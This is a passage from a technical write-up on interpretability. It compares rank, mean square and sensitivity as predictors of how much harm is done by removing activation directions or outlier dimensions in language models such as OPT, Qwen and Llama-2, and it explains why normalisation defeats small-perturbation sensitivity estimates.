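A third candidate is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the activation moves a given distance along a direction. After the last layer, we can write this down exactly, apart from the final rescaling. Let w_a and w_b be the output directions for the correct token and a rival. Removing u₁, …, u_k changes the correct token's lead by

−[(u₁·h)(w_a − w_b)·u₁ + … + (u_k·h)(w_a − w_b)·u_k]

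Each term is the size of the activation's component along a removed direction, multiplied by how much the lead depends on that direction. Rank gives only the number of terms, and mean square measures only the first factor. Removing a small component can therefore do serious harm if the lead depends on it strongly, while removing a large one that the lead doesn't depend on does none.

Stevinson and colleagues proved a related result for simple linear classifiers, showing that the most damaging input change of a given size is the one that moves the activation farthest along w_b − w_a. Attacks found by a standard search algorithm closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. These results support the formula but don't show how well it predicts collateral damage, because they come from attacks on classifiers rather than from removing directions in language models.

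Removing more directions can do less damage to performance, because directions can contribute to the correct token's lead with opposite signs. If two directions contribute +3 and −3, removing both leaves the lead unchanged, while removing only the first lowers it by 3. If the outliers in OPT 13B do cancel one another, zeroing two of the four could do more harm than zeroing all of them.

For earlier layers, we can estimate sensitivity by moving the activation slightly and measuring how the output changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found large differences in sensitivity, which suggests that this estimate could be a much better predictor than rank. The table compares the three predictors on the clearest cases. For sensitivity, it uses measured contributions to token scores where they exist, and otherwise the effect of small changes.

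| Edit | Observed harm | Predicted from rank | Predicted from mean square | Predicted from sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 30% of directions deleted, OPT-6.7B | Small | Large | Small | Not measured |
| Outlier dimensions zeroed, Qwen 14B | Large | Small | Large | Large |
| Outlier dimensions zeroed, OPT 13B | Almost none | Small | Large | Small, if they cancel |
| Massive activations zeroed, Llama-2-7B | Collapse | Small | Depends on scaling | Small |

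Sensitivity fails in the last row because of normalisation. Suppose a token's activation has one massive component of 2,500, and the rest has a combined length of 25. Rescaling the activation to length 1 shrinks the rest to a length of about 0.01. Changing the massive component by 5% changes that length by only about 0.0005, so the model seems insensitive to the component. Removing the component raises the length of the rest to 1, so later layers receive it at 100 times its usual size.

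Small test movements therefore can't reveal this kind of dependence. The estimate has to cover the whole distance that the removal moves the activation, and the surest way to do that is to carry out the removal and measure the effect.
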